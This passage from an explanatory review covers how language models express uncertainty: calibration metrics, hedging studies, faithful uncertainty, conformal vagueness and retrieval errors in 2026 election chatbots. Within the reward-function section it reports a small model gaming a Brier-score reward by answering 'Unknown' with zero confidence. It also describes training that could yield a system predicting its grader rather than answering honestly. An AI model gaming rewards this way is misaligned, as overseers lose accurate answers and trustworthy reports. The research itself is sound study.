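where P(*c*) is the probability of meaning *c*. If all ten answers name KVOS-TV in different words, the entropy is 0. If five name KVOS-TV and five KIRO-TV, it is about 0.69.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, this method had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats two wordings of one answer as different answers. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all long since superseded. The method also misses consistent errors, in newer models as well as these. A model that names KIRO-TV all ten times, for example, has an entropy of 0 but is still wrong. Farquhar and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to detect arbitrary errors, not consistent ones.

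Yona and colleagues suspect that the gap is fundamental, at least for rare facts. They note that classifiers trained to detect truth from a model's internal activations often fail on new kinds of questions, and that models make some errors with high internal confidence. The opposing view is that models encode more about the truth than current methods can extract. The jump from 0.69 to 0.79 gives that view some support, because only the method changed. But it doesn't show whether any method could get close to 1 on facts that a model has learned wrongly.

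### What it costs to remove the errors

Yona and colleagues ran a simulation to show what an AUROC in this range means in practice. It uses 25,000 invented answers, 75% of them right and 25% wrong, and no language model.

They first gave every answer a random confidence score between 0 and 1. They drew scores for right answers from a beta distribution with parameters 1.8 and 1.0, which leans towards high values, and scores for wrong answers from a beta distribution with parameters 1.0 and 1.3, which leans towards low values. The two distributions overlap heavily, and the AUROC is 0.71.

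Next they calibrated the scores with isotonic regression. This method replaces each score with the accuracy observed at about that level, and never gives a higher score a lower value. Calibration was then almost perfect, so any remaining loss must come from the overlap between the scores of right and wrong answers.

Finally, Yona and colleagues raised a threshold step by step, withheld all answers below it, and counted the rest. The two distributions roughly predict the result. Above a raw score *t*, a share 1 − *t*¹·⁸ of the right answers remains, and a share (1 − *t*)¹·³ of the wrong ones. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% means keeping only a fifth of the wrong answers, which requires *t* ≈ 0.71. At that threshold, the model withholds about 54% of the right answers, close to the 52% that Yona and colleagues report from their simulated data.

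The 5% is a share of all questions, not of the answers given. Using the paper's figure of 52%, out of 100 questions the model would answer 36 correctly and 5 wrongly, and would decline 59. About 12% of the answers a user received would therefore be wrong. Taking the two distributions literally, the model would have to withhold about 97% of its right answers to bring that share down to 5%. The exact number means little, because it depends on the shape of the curves at the very top of the scale, where they are least likely to match a real model. Still, the headline result understates how many right answers the model would have to withhold to limit errors to 5% of the answers users see.

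Better discrimination lets a model remove errors while losing far fewer right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the same cut from 25% to 5% loses about 28% of the right answers, and the loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. AUROC alone doesn't determine the loss, however. Model B, with an AUROC of 0.81, can go from 40 errors to 5 by withholding the answers it gives with 30% confidence, which loses 15 of its 60 right answers, or 25%. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the whole curve of right answers against errors instead of reporting an ECE or an AUROC.

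In the simulation, a withheld answer has no value and every answer given is a flat assertion. Yona and colleagues instead propose giving the doubtful answers with a hedge that matches the model's internal confidence.

### Hedges that models add unprompted

Most of these AUROCs are calculated from numbers that users never see. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues examined the ordinary wording of answers. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and two generations of Google's Gemma (3 27B and 4 31B). Each question had a complete version and a version that left out the person or thing it was about. For example, "Geronimo" became "this chief" in a question about which tribe he led. The prompt asked for accurate and concise answers but did not mention confidence.

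Two raters graded the answers and sorted their wording into three levels: "hedged" (such as "I think" or "might"), "qualified" ("likely" and "generally", but also plain statements), and "assertive" (such as "definitely"). When the models received incomplete questions, they asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. They answered the rest as if nothing were missing, and their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

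Most wrong answers (75.3%) had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedging was of some use in identifying errors. But the AUROC of the three-level code was only 0.56, mainly because hedges were rare. The reported rates imply about 200 hedged answers among 1,169. A user who ignored all of them would lower the error rate from about 44% to 40% but lose about 72 right answers.

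These figures combine complete questions with incomplete ones, which lacked their subject, but the pattern is similar in each set. On complete questions, the models hedged 22.3% of their wrong answers and 8.2% of their right ones. On incomplete questions, the rates were 27.3% and 16.4%. The models were wrong more often on incomplete questions, but they did not hedge their wrong answers significantly more often.

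The 75.3% figure is probably too high for anyone who counts "likely" as a hedge, as most linguists would. Sadi and colleagues grouped answers containing "likely" with plain statements, and it is unclear how many of these answers there were. The raters' agreement on wording was mediocre at first (a kappa of 0.50) and became perfect only after they reread the definitions and scored the wording again. The researchers also later relabelled 247 replies for correctness, because both raters had marked many requests for clarification as errors.

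The study has other limits. Its test has only 142 questions, 14 of which refer to answer options that the models never saw. The three reasoning models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and the two Gemma models ran with reasoning turned off. The study included no closed frontier models. The request for concise answers may also have discouraged hedging. The study is still good evidence that default wording can be a poor guide to errors, but it provides little evidence about how the strongest current models hedge when they have time to reason.

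### Calibrating the reader instead of the text

Longer answers make calibration harder to define, because a paragraph contains many claims and has no single confidence level. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), by Band, Li and colleagues, offered an influential early solution by testing the reader's forecasts instead of the text. A reader sees a paragraph, later faces a question on its topic, and assigns probabilities to possible answers. The model is calibrated if the reader's forecasts are, meaning that 40% of the answers given a 40% probability are right. This definition covers percentages, hedges and lists of alternatives, since only their effect on the forecast matters. It also makes calibration depend on the audience, so a paragraph might be calibrated for readers who take "fairly sure" to mean 70% but not for those who take it to mean 90%.

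Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model, to meet this definition. They sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had a stronger model summarise them, stating its confidence in each claim based on how often the claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one group as the performer of a song and 5% named another, the summary would give those percentages. They fine-tuned the small model on these summaries, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to increase a reward. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader assigned to the correct answer after reading the paragraph.

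Human readers' forecasts on trivia questions had an ECE of 0.163 after the first stage and 0.116 after the second. Accuracy matched or exceeded that of a version trained only to be factual. GPT-4 was far more accurate but led to a similar ECE, so a model can be about as well calibrated as another that is much more accurate. The experiment favoured the method in some respects, because readers were told to ignore what they already knew and many of the confidence statements were explicit percentages, which leave little room for interpretation.

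Later work has taken two approaches. In one, Yeh and colleagues leave the model unchanged and rewrite its answers. They estimate confidence, correct the estimate using questions with known answers, and have a language model add a hedge that matches the corrected value. This improved calibration, though the study again used language models in place of human readers. The rewriting is meant to preserve the content, so it can make a wrong answer sound less sure but does not correct it.

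Other researchers train models to state a numerical confidence in their own answers. If the reward is only the negative Brier score for the model's own answer, a model that states its true probability *p* of being correct has an expected reward of −*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 0 or 1. A certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence therefore receives the same reward as a certainly right one with 100%. Band and colleagues' reward avoids this problem because it depends on the probability given to the *correct* answer.

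Tan, Lin and colleagues showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) that small models find this shortcut. Qwen 2.5 3B answered 95% of easy mathematics problems correctly when it was rewarded only for correctness, but 0.03% when it was rewarded only for its Brier score. In some cases it answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated if the grader counts that answer as wrong.

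The remedy is to reward correctness as well. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues give one point for a right answer and subtract the Brier penalty. A model that honestly reports its chance *p* of being right then has an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which always rises with *p*. But if the penalty counts double, the expected reward becomes *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 50%. On those questions, the model does better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong, which earns zero. Tan and colleagues observed this kind of loss of accuracy, and it was proportionally largest on the hardest questions.

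Damani and colleagues tested their version on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Ordinary training for correctness produced a model with 63.0% accuracy, an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The last three figures are what one would expect from a model that always claims certainty. Training with the combined reward lowered the ECE to 0.03 and raised the AUROC to 0.69. The resulting model was almost perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy was 62.1%, so it still got about 38% of the questions wrong.

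## Should the words match the model's own confidence?

Calibration is a property of many answers together, but someone who asks about one television series wants to know how doubtful that one answer is. Yona and colleagues therefore propose faithful uncertainty as a different goal, meaning that each answer should express as much confidence as the model has in it. A model that names KIRO-TV in six runs out of ten should say something like "probably KIRO-TV", and a model that names it every time should give it without a hedge. Both replies would be faithful, although KIRO-TV is the wrong station.

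### Measuring the match

The definition goes back to a 2024 paper by Yona, Aharoni and Geva. It needs two numbers for each claim. The first is internal confidence. An evaluator asks the model the same question *k* more times and counts the answers that contradict the claim:

confidence = 1 − (number of contradicting answers) / *k*

"KIRO-TV" and "I think it was KIRO, in Seattle" do not contradict each other, so they count as agreement. The second number is decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give the claim on the strength of the wording alone. In practice, another language model usually estimates it. The faithfulness of a response is one minus the average gap between the two numbers:

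faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over all claims in the response

Suppose four of ten new answers contradict "KIRO-TV", so the model's confidence is 0.6. The reply "It debuted on KIRO-TV", with a decisiveness of 0.95, would score 0.65, while "It was probably KIRO-TV", with a decisiveness of 0.7, would score 0.9. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, which is KVOS-TV.

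A model can be faithful or calibrated without being both. If its internal confidence is 90% on a set of answers but only 60% of them are right, "almost certainly" is faithful for each answer but far too strong for the set as a whole. A model that says "I'm 60% sure" about every answer is perfectly calibrated if 60% of them are right, but it understates its confidence in answers that it repeats in every run and overstates its confidence in answers that it hardly ever repeats.

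To compare models, researchers average faithfulness over all levels of internal confidence, weighting each level equally. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. A model that states everything flatly does score 0.5, because its faithfulness at confidence *c* is *c*, which averages 0.5 between 0 and 1. But a model that expresses 50% confidence in every answer scores 0.75, because the average gap between its expressed and internal confidence is only 0.25, even though its hedges give the reader no information about which answers it is more confident in. A good score is therefore weak evidence unless the wording also rises and falls with internal confidence.

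### The argument, premise by premise

Yona and colleagues start from the premise that models can't fully separate their errors from their knowledge. Published AUROCs support this for current methods. Yona and colleagues also cite mathematical results, including Kalai and Vempala's proof that a calibrated model must sometimes produce false statements about facts it can't infer from other facts. This is weaker support, because a model could make unavoidable errors and still have some signal that marks them. More relevantly, Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess misbehaviour. The models learned to report deliberate violations of safety rules, but the skill did not carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally. The failure of one training method is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish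 it.

The next premise is that a model that abstains whenever it is unsure loses right answers, as the simulation by Yona and colleagues illustrates. Whether abstaining is still better depends on the stakes. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 60% in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. Abstaining on all of them prevents 40 errors but loses 60 right answers, so it is better only if a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is plausible for a question about a drug dose and much less so for one about a television station. A hedge changes the balance only if it leads readers to check the answer or rely on it less.

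The argument also assumes that a model's internal confidence can be determined even where the truth can't. Yona and colleagues point out that this confidence is a fact about the model, so a model could in principle learn to express it without knowing anything more about the world. Researchers can compute it by sampling the model many times, which gives them a training target without fact-checking. But a model writing a single reply has to get the same information from its computation in that one run, and only experiments can show how well models do this.

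Yona and colleagues conclude that an unsure model should answer and express its doubt. They add that only confident errors should count as hallucinations, but this definition doesn't follow from their premises. Someone can prefer "probably KIRO-TV" to no answer and still count it as a hallucination if it is wrong.

The best argument for the narrow definition is that it picks out the errors that destroy trust. Patients don't expect a doctor to know everything, but they do expect to hear whether they are getting a diagnosis or a hunch. Counting every error alike also gives developers no reason to prefer a model that admits when it is guessing. But hedging a false claim doesn't make it true. If a model states the 100 answers above without hedging, 40 are hallucinations under either definition. If it adds "probably" to each, none are hallucinations under the narrow definition, but 40 are still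 false, and anyone who copies one into an article may leave out the "probably". The narrow definition is defensible as long as evaluators also report the overall error rate.

### Do hedging words track internal confidence?

A model might use "perhaps" where most people would say "almost certainly". This would confuse readers at first, but they could learn the model's usage if it were consistent. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence over the sentences that contained it. They checked how well this average predicted internal confidence in other sentences with the same phrase.

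On new questions from the same dataset, the prediction was off by 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. On other datasets it was off by 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so the same phrase meant different things in different subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but its phrases differed very little in internal confidence, which makes them easy to predict from but of little use to a reader.

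For most of the models Liu and Cohan tested, readers can learn something from whether an answer is hedged, but little from the choice between "likely" and "possibly". Most models kept their phrases in a stable order across datasets only when "no hedge" counted as one of the phrases. Removing it lowered the rank correlation between datasets, where 1 means an identical order, from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The correlation did not fall for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

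Yona and colleagues cite two studies in which reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, expressed their confidence better than other models. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found a less favourable result when they compared ordinary models with versions trained on another model's written reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training. Its internal confidence, estimated from its hidden states and word probabilities, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89, and its faithfulness dropped from 0.82 to 0.53. The training had made the model write with more hesitation and self-correction without lowering its internal confidence. The two findings may be compatible, because Gani and colleagues scored the wording of every step in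 the working, while earlier research mostly looked at confidence in the final answer.

Their results also cast doubt on the premise that a model has an internal confidence that can be measured. They estimated it in three ways for the same texts. Decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with confidence calculated from word probabilities, but only 0.10 with confidence calculated by resampling each step ten times. No wording can match both estimates if they differ this much. Resampling is probably less suitable for reasoning than for short answers, because a model can take a different but equally valid next step. Repeated answers to a question like the one about KVOS-TV are much easier to compare.

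Prompting can improve faithfulness in some models. *MetaFaith* (2025) introduces a method of the same name that tells a model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty, and reports gains in faithfulness of up to 61%. Gani and colleagues tried the same kind of prompt on reasoning models and found almost no change in faithfulness, although accuracy improved.

### The same test in seven languages

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that a hedged answer might express, using 80 answers per language. The average range was 39% to 61% in English, 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese, so even within one language a typical phrase covered more than 20 percentage points. Compared with English speakers, Italian and Hindi speakers read more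 confidence into the weakest phrases, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest.

Terranova and colleagues then tested 23 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options were the best calibrated signal, followed by agreement between repeated answers, then hedges, and finally percentages that the models stated themselves. Some models stated less than 25% confidence in their chosen answer to a four-option question, even though a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. Calibration was significantly better in English than in every other language except French, and the link between language and calibration remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

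These figures compare confidence with accuracy, so they test faithfulness only indirectly. But if the probabilities match accuracy fairly well and the wording does not, the wording cannot match the probabilities either. The probabilities lost their advantage on open questions, where the calibration error was very poor for both average word probability (0.54) and hedges (0.49). The human ratings also come from only seven to ten people per language. Terranova and colleagues excluded raters whose readings of very strong or very weak phrases seemed implausible, including three of the ten Hindi speakers, but some of these people may simply have understood the phrases differently.

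### Training a model to match

Training has produced the largest improvement so far. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first had a model write a confidence score after each sentence. During training, the model answered each question several times and received a higher reward when its scores matched how closely its answers agreed. Smaller rewards for accuracy, calibration and correct format kept the model from neglecting these.

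The model also had to predict how faithful its scores would be. If a response was already more faithful than the average for that question, an accurate prediction gave the response more weight in training. This extra step raised Qwen3-8B's average faithfulness from 0.51 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.83. A second language model then turned the scores into hedges that suited the text.

| Model | Faithfulness of the wording | Answers that were right |
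|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 0.82 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5, with a prompt for faithfulness | 0.61 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a prompt for faithfulness | 0.70 | 78% |

Newer models have since replaced the two large ones, but the comparison is still useful. After training, Llama was considerably more faithful than Gemini but wrong almost three times as often. Liu and colleagues warn that faithfulness does not replace verification.

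A model that hedged every answer equally could score about 0.75, so a score of 0.83 alone would not show much. But Liu and colleagues also report that the trained models did about equally well at all levels of internal confidence, whereas a constant hedge would do well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. The result would be more secure if outsiders replicated it, because Liu and Cohan helped write nearly all the faithfulness tests described here, and Yona helped write some.

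### Objections

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, even a hedged wrong answer left people worse off than no AI answer. Defenders of faithful uncertainty can reply that the realistic alternative is often the same wrong answer without a hedge, which misled people more. This reply is fair for general-purpose chatbots but weaker where a developer could make the system decline to answer or refer the user to a reliable source.

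Confident errors remain as well. If a model wrongly names KIRO-TV in 95 runs out of 100, faithful uncertainty requires it to sound almost certain. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can remove them. Readers who learn that the model hedges when it is unsure might check its unhedged answers less and so be more exposed to these mistakes.

Some developers may worry that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues respond that hedges can be local, attached to one date or one line of code, and that creative writing is outside their proposal. In *MetaFaith*, human raters preferred the method's answers 83% of the time over answers from a simpler prompt that also asked for uncertainty. Because both prompts asked for hedging, this result is weak evidence about whether users prefer hedged or flat answers. In the study by Kim and colleagues,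 participants who saw first-person hedges were less keen to use the system.

Researchers who expect better probes to find the truth inside a model may consider this premature. Yona and colleagues reply that confidence signals are usable now. The two approaches are compatible, but a good probe would expose a weakness in the goal of faithfulness. Suppose a model answered "KIRO-TV" in 95 of 100 runs and a reliable probe marked the answer as doubtful. "Possibly KIRO-TV" would then be more useful to the reader than a flat statement, but it would score lower for faithfulness.

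The hardest objection to settle is that a model may learn to express doubt in ways unconnected to its internal confidence. For example, it could hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure. Fixed training examples encourage this because they may teach a model to say "I don't know" about a fact it would get right. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the training target from the model's current answers. Their models trained only on trivia questions but also improved on mathematics. Hedging on obscure topics would not explain that improvement, though hedging on questions that look difficult might. Yona and colleagues point to stricter tests, such as altering a model's internal activations to see whether its reports change accordingly, or checking whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can.

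### When honest answers are true

Yona and colleagues call faithful uncertainty a form of honesty. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define honesty differently and prove when it guarantees truth. In their terms, an answer about an unknown quantity *Y* is *truthful* if it gives the actual value. It is *honest* if it gives the value *y* that the system considers most probable, given what it observes:

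P(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ P(*Y* = *y*′ | observations) for every alternative *y*′

Friedl and colleagues treat a question as a request for a best guess, and they judge honesty by the probabilities in the system's own model of the world. If a system gives KIRO-TV a probability of 40% and every other station less, it is honest when it says "KIRO-TV" without a hedge, though the same reply would score badly for faithfulness. Friedl and colleagues note that a request for degrees of belief would need another definition of honesty.

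They illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen. The linesmen are right 99% of the time, but this time they wrongly signal offside and the referee follows them. The call is honest but false, and nobody with the same information could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who never make mistakes, but believes they have taken bribes and overrules a correct signal. This call is also honest, but it is false because the referee is wrong about the linesmen.

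Honest and truthful answers coincide under two conditions. First, the observations must settle the matter, so that someone with a correct model of the world would give the true value a probability of 1. Second, the system must be capable enough. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that as a system approaches the best possible performance under every change to its environment, its model of that environment approaches the correct one. A sufficiently capable system must therefore give the true value a probability above one half, so its best guess, and hence its honest answer, is always true.

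The theorem covers almost all environments in which the system makes one decision, that decision affects only its reward, and the best way of deciding changes when the environment does. The system must also divide the world into the same variables as its developers and make no mistakes about what it observes. A language model that has not retained which station *To Serve and Protect* debuted on does not meet these conditions, so a reader could not learn the station from it even if it were honest.

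Rewarding true answers can fail to make a model honest even if every grade is correct. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels code as correct or faulty. A system could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both strategies earn full marks until the code contains a bug that the engineer would miss. They prove that a training method that does not favor any of the equally capable systems cannot guarantee the honest one, but they do not show how often training would produce the other one. Training for faithful uncertainty is less prone to this problem because researchers can calculate the target from repeated answers instead of asking a person what is true.

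### Making the claim less specific

A model with low confidence in a claim can also make a less specific one without hedging. For example, it can say that a railway station opened "in the 1840s" instead of "in 1843". In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) turn this into a procedure with a statistical guarantee. They treat a claim as the set of possible situations in which it would be true. "In 1843" allows few situations, "in the 1840s" allows more, and "I don't know" allows all of them, so abstention is the extreme case of vagueness.

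Their method has five steps:

1. Ask the model the question many times. Jiang and colleagues used 100 answers per question from Llama 3 8B.
2. Group answers with the same meaning and count each group. For the railway station, the result might be 40 for 1843, 25 for 1844, 20 for 1847 and 15 for 1852.
3. Start with the largest group and add the others in order of similarity. This gives a series of growing sets: 1843 alone, then 1843 and 1844, and so on.
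4. Have a stronger model, GPT-4o, write a claim for each set that covers the answers in it and excludes the rest. "In the 1840s" covers 85 of the 100 answers here.
5. Use questions with known answers to decide how many of the 100 answers a claim must cover.

Similarity matters in the third step because a set of unrelated answers has no natural description. For the date of Brexit, the method would group 2020 with 2019 before adding 2016, even if 2016 were the more frequent answer. In the fourth step, GPT-4o had to treat the answers as the beliefs of someone who makes mistakes. Otherwise, it tended to write a claim that did not cover the false ones.

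The guarantee comes from the last step. For each possible threshold λ, a statistical test asks whether the known questions rule out an error rate above a chosen limit ε. The method uses only thresholds that pass, which ensures that

P(error rate at λ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With ε = 10% and α = 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the calibration questions lead to a threshold at which no more than 10% of claims are false. This applies to the average over further questions of the same kind. It does not give each claim a 90% chance of being true, and it need not hold for questions on other subjects.

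On SimpleQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range and rose as the claims became vaguer. On SimpleQA, however, the tolerated error rates ran from 55% to 95%, because Llama 3 8B answers so few of the questions correctly. Jiang and colleagues report that their small model beat GPT-4o's 38.2% on this test, but they had changed the grading so that less specific answers could count as correct, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

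Making a claim vaguer to raise confidence in it removes information. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to rewrite claims at a requested level of confidence. It left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level. It changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" first to "in the year 1994" and then, for still higher confidence, to a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate". The last version is probably true but useless to anyone who wants to know the date. Vagueness doesn't always make a claim true, either. When the model wrongly named Kyiv as the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman, one vaguer version was "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", which was also wrong.

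Only some questions allow a less specific answer that is still useful. A model unsure whether the answer is KVOS-TV or KIRO-TV can truthfully say "a station in Washington State". If it were unsure between KVOS-TV and a station in Florida, the most specific natural description covering both might be "a US station", which is already in the question.

"In the 1840s" also leaves out the model's best guess, 1843, and a reader may not realise there was any doubt. "Probably 1843" gives that guess but is false if the station opened in 1844. An answer can combine the two, as in "in the 1840s, probably 1843". The reader then gets a safer claim and a specific year to check, and an evaluator can grade the decade and the year separately.

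## What retrieval and citation add, and what they leave unchecked

A system that is unsure of a fact can look it up instead of hedging or giving a vaguer answer. Retrieval, or fetching documents for the model to draw on, helps most with facts that few texts mention and facts that have changed since the model's training. But a retrieved document can be wrong or out of date, and a model can misuse an accurate, current one.

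In Arizona's 2026 elections, voters had five calendar days after Election Day to fix a ballot signature that officials couldn't verify. When de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models about this deadline with web search enabled, every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old limit of five business days at least once. Election Day was 3 November, so a voter who followed the old rule could have turned up on 10 November, two days after the deadline.

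### Where errors enter

The model first has to decide whether to search. If it answers the Arizona question without searching, it relies on parameters that may predate the change in the law. In the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, some replies cited no source although search was available, probably because the model had not used it. Only a third of these replies were complete, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were. Across all replies, 71% of those in English and 55% of those in Spanish were accurate and complete. The models chose when to search, so the questions they answered without searching may have differed from the rest, but the gap is large.

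Next, the model writes a query. A query like "Arizona signature deadline" omits the year and may bring up pages about 2024. A model that is wrong about the current year may also put the wrong year in its query. DeepSeek V4 Pro treated the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 replies, although the replies alone don't show whether this affected its queries.

The search engine returns a list of pages, and the model selects from it. In a Washington Post investigation, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) traced one error to an inaccurate page. ChatGPT placed an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district and cited myvotega.com, which had the same mistake. The site labels much of its content as AI-generated. Its owner, who told the reporters "I'm just a guy with a laptop," has since corrected the page.

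A model can also misread a page, especially one that describes a complicated rule. One question was whether an Ohio voter who had missed the deadline for changing their address could still vote. Seven of the twelve replies were inaccurate or outdated, and models often simplified the rules about which polling place to use. This looks like a reading error, though an oversimplified source could have led to the same mistakes.

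A model can drop qualifications when it composes its answer. Utah requires postal voters to provide four identifying digits, but officials can still count a ballot without them by verifying the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 replies mentioned the signature check. Of 36 replies to related questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those mentioned the signature check. The other five could lead a voter to think a ballot without the digits was void.

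Finally, the model attaches its citations. A link at the end of a paragraph may support only one of the claims in it. The model may also draw a claim from its parameters and cite a page it did not use, as Abbas and colleagues documented.

### Four checks on a cited claim

Anyone checking a cited answer can ask four separate questions. Is the source right and up to date? Does it contain enough to answer the question? Does it support the claim? And did the model use it to write the answer, or attach it afterwards? The following invented replies to the Arizona question show that whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true.

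| Reply | Cited page | Does the page support it? | Is it true for 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Five calendar days" | Current official page that gives this limit | Yes | Yes |
| "Five business days" | Old official page that gives this limit | Yes | No |
| "Five calendar days" | Page about registering to vote | No | Yes |
| "Seven business days" | Page about registering to vote | No | No |

A check that only compares each reply with its cited page would accept "five business days". To catch the error, the reader would have to notice the page's date or know that the law had changed. The same check would reject "five calendar days" if it cited the registration page, even though the claim is true.

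*To Serve and Protect* debuted on KVOS-TV, but the British Columbia privacy commissioner's report on the series would not support that claim because it doesn't name a station. A reader who checked the report would be right to distrust the citation, but that would not mean the series debuted elsewhere.

The report is also an insufficient source for this question, so a model that finds only the report should search again or tell the user that it has not found the station. Chatbots sometimes answer without an adequate source. In the test by Schaul and Duncan, Google's AI Mode put an address in Maryland's 5th congressional district instead of the 4th. It also listed Representative Steny Hoyer as facing an unnamed Republican challenger, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. The missing name suggests that the chatbot had no current source for the race.

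An evaluator can test whether a model used a page by editing the page before the model receives it. If the evaluator changes "calendar" to "business" and the reply still gives five calendar days, the model probably relied on its parameters or on another page. This hardly matters to someone who reads a single true and well-supported reply, but a model that answers from its parameters and adds links afterwards may keep giving the old limit in later replies, after the official page has changed.

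### Error rates with and without browsing

The most direct way to measure what search adds is to give the same model the same questions with search on and off. OpenAI made such a comparison in late 2025 and published charts, but most readers learned of them through secondary reports. A blog post, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), quotes Mashable's figures for three models. These figures are evidently for models without browsing, since the post adds that GPT-5.2's rate drops when browsing is on. Aigazine gives lower figures for the same models but doesn't say whether browsing was on.

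| Model | Responses with a major error, apparently without browsing | Responses with a major error, probably with browsing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 16.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.9% | 5.8% |

The lower figures seem to be the ones with browsing. OpenAI reports that, with search on, responses with errors were 30% less common for GPT-5.2 Thinking than for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The drop from 8.8% to 5.8% is a 34% reduction, which is closer to that figure than the 14% reduction from 12.7% to 10.9%.

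If this reading is right, browsing prevented between about a third and just over half of the faulty responses. GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 without browsing but worse with it, so recalling facts and using search results well seem to be partly separate skills.

A hallucination rate depends on whether it counts claims or responses. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in each of five fields, including law and current events. This is presumably the share of claims that were wrong. If each response contains eight claims, and each claim has an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, about 6% of responses will contain an error.

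Results from different tests can't be combined into one trend either. In an older OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, GPT-5 Thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong and the earlier model o3 got 12.7% wrong. Aigazine reports 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, so the prompts, the grading or the model must have changed. The older chart shows that the error rates of two models with browsing on can differ almost threefold.

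OpenAI has since replaced all these models, and its later figures do not allow the same comparison. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.3 Instant reduced hallucinations relative to its predecessor by 26.8% with web access and by 19.7% without it. These figures do not show how much web access itself affects the error rate.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 in conversations that users had flagged for errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that an August version of Sol had error rates roughly 60% below those of GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, also in flagged conversations. None of these results separates answers with browsing from answers without it.

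The August document mentions web access only for the model that grades the answers. A grader with web access might find the same faulty page as the model it is grading, and so mark the error as correct.

### Chatbots and the 2026 US elections

Election rules and races are a hard test for retrieval because they differ from place to place and pages about past elections stay online. De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish. The Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of them.

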